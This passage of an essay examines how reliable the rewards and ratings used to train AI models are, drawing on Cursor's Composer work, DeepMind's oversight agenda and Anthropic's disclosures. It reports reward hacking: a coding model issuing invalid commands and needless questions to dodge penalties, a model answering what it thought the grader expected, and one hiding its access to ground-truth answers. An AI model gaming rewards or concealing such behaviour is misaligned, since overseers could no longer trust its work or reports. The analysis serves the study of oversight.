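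The helpfulness score came from a reward model, so the table does not prove that people received worse help, but it does show that rewards learned from users can conflict with rewards learned from paid annotators. Across ten earlier models, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from real users. A developer could predict approval that well and still not know how many wrong answers users had accepted.

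Users' later actions can be more informative than their clicks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training a coding model on the behaviour of people using Cursor, a programming tool. The team can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These signals arrive within about an hour, when a programmer may already have run the code, so they are a little closer to hindsight feedback. However, edits also stay in the code when they contain bugs that nobody has noticed.

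The model found two ways around this reward. The team had been discarding examples with invalid tool commands, so the model learned to issue such commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Both behaviors let it avoid penalties for likely failures, much as a policy might exploit predictable spot checks. The team began counting invalid commands as failures and, after noticing a steep fall in the rate of edits, changed the reward for editing.

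Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with when real users are trying to finish real work. That is plausible for broken commands and endless questions, which annoy people immediately, but less so for convincing mistakes, because users who are convinced have no reason to complain.

### What laboratories say about their own safeguards

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for supervising very capable systems. They propose showing raters AI-written critiques and having AI systems debate each other's answers, and they warn that a persuasive explanation could make raters defer. They also discuss biases that training could exploit, such as a preference for longer answers, which may grow when raters are tired or unmotivated to read closely. One remedy they suggest is to model the bias and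 correct the ratings for it.

Shah and colleagues expect cheaper AI judges to do much of the work and pass uncertain cases to more expensive oversight, because money and raters' attention are limited. They would test the judges with known failures, made by altering real data so slightly that the judges could not recognise a test. Questions with known answers, mixed into a rater's work, test human raters in the same way. But they call their paper a research agenda and do not report that Google's production raters or judges work this way.

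There is little public evidence that AI developers have put critiques into practice. In June 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to build models like CriticGPT into the process by which its contractors rate answers, but the announcement reported no results from that work. In 2025, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind called the evidence on AI help for raters "promising but mixed". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, find no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight methods in production. The nearest exception is probably DeepSeekMath-V2, whose expert graders read a critic's analyses, but that was a specialised model for mathematical proofs.

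Questions with known answers are better established in research. The bugs planted for CriticGPT's training measurably affected how consistently contractors judged critiques. This finding does not show how often ordinary ChatGPT raters are given questions with known answers, or how many they get wrong.

Expert audits are mostly a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to select pieces of AI research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain the work without AI help. Development of any piece they could not explain would stop until they could. The audits would test developers rather than raters, but they are motivated by the same problem of people approving work they have not understood. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as the volume of code grew. They also quote Daniel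 Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Fewer comments suggest thinner review, but they do not measure how many faults got through.

### Checks on training rewards

Anthropic gives more detail about how it checks what its training rewards. Its 2025 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4 includes a review of behaviour during reinforcement learning. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, covers evaluating training environments, monitoring training data, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitoring. In a correction three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that the red-teaming had tested one key component, not the full system.

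These checks can miss errors for a long time. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a forum post, cites Anthropic's disclosure that a technical fault had exposed about 8% of chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) to the reward function. The fault affected Mythos Preview and two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before anyone noticed.

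Using a model's reasoning to determine its reward complicates the case for fuller observation. Training can then make the reasoning look better without improving the behaviour, and reviewers lose a useful source of evidence. Shah and colleagues similarly caution that a model rewarded according to a monitor's verdicts may learn to hide bad behaviour. A developer may therefore want to show auditors some of the record but keep that part out of the reward.

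Rewards based on known answers can also go wrong in real training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a training episode in which Claude Mythos 5.2 gave the answer it thought the grader expected instead of the one it believed was right. If the expected answer is wrong, training rewards the mistake even though no rater has been fooled. One episode cannot show how often this happens. The system card for Mythos Preview describes a case in which, according to Anthropic, the model hid its access to the ground-truth answer. A correct answer obtained that way would pass a check without showing that the model could solve the problem.

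Published measurements usually concern the finished model. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The model was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but also invented factual claims slightly more often. Accuracy and invented claims can both increase if a model declines fewer questions. In an invented example, an older model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 15 wrongly and declines 25, while a newer one answers 68 correctly and 18 wrongly and declines 14. Rewarding confidence could produce this pattern, but so could other parts of training. Anthropic's finding also does not include how often people believed the wrong answers.

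### What outsiders cannot learn

None of these publications gives an error rate for the raters who produce a laboratory's everyday training data. OpenAI's 6% figure comes closest, but it dates from 2024, covers only answers with the top rating and measures disagreement between two raters, so it excludes mistakes that both raters missed. A laboratory could publish a much better figure by having experts check a random sample of rated answers, including rejected ones, and reporting t and f separately for each kind of task.

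Outsiders also cannot learn what share of the training data anyone verifies, or how laboratories choose that share. A company that says it checks answers against ground truth might check most of its mathematics problems and almost none of its medical or career advice. As the deterrence calculation showed, checking 6% of answers might be enough if the penalty for mistakes is large, but far too little if it is small. Outsiders would therefore also need to know the penalty, and whether the policy could predict which answers would go unchecked.

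The most useful missing evidence is a comparison of finished models. McAleese and colleagues considered it ideal, but too expensive, to compare policies trained with and without critiques for the raters, and none of these publications reports that test. A laboratory could run a similar comparison for user feedback by training the same model with and without the thumbs signal, then having independent raters judge wrong answers from each version. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update include neither that comparison nor a false positive rate for the version OpenAI restored.
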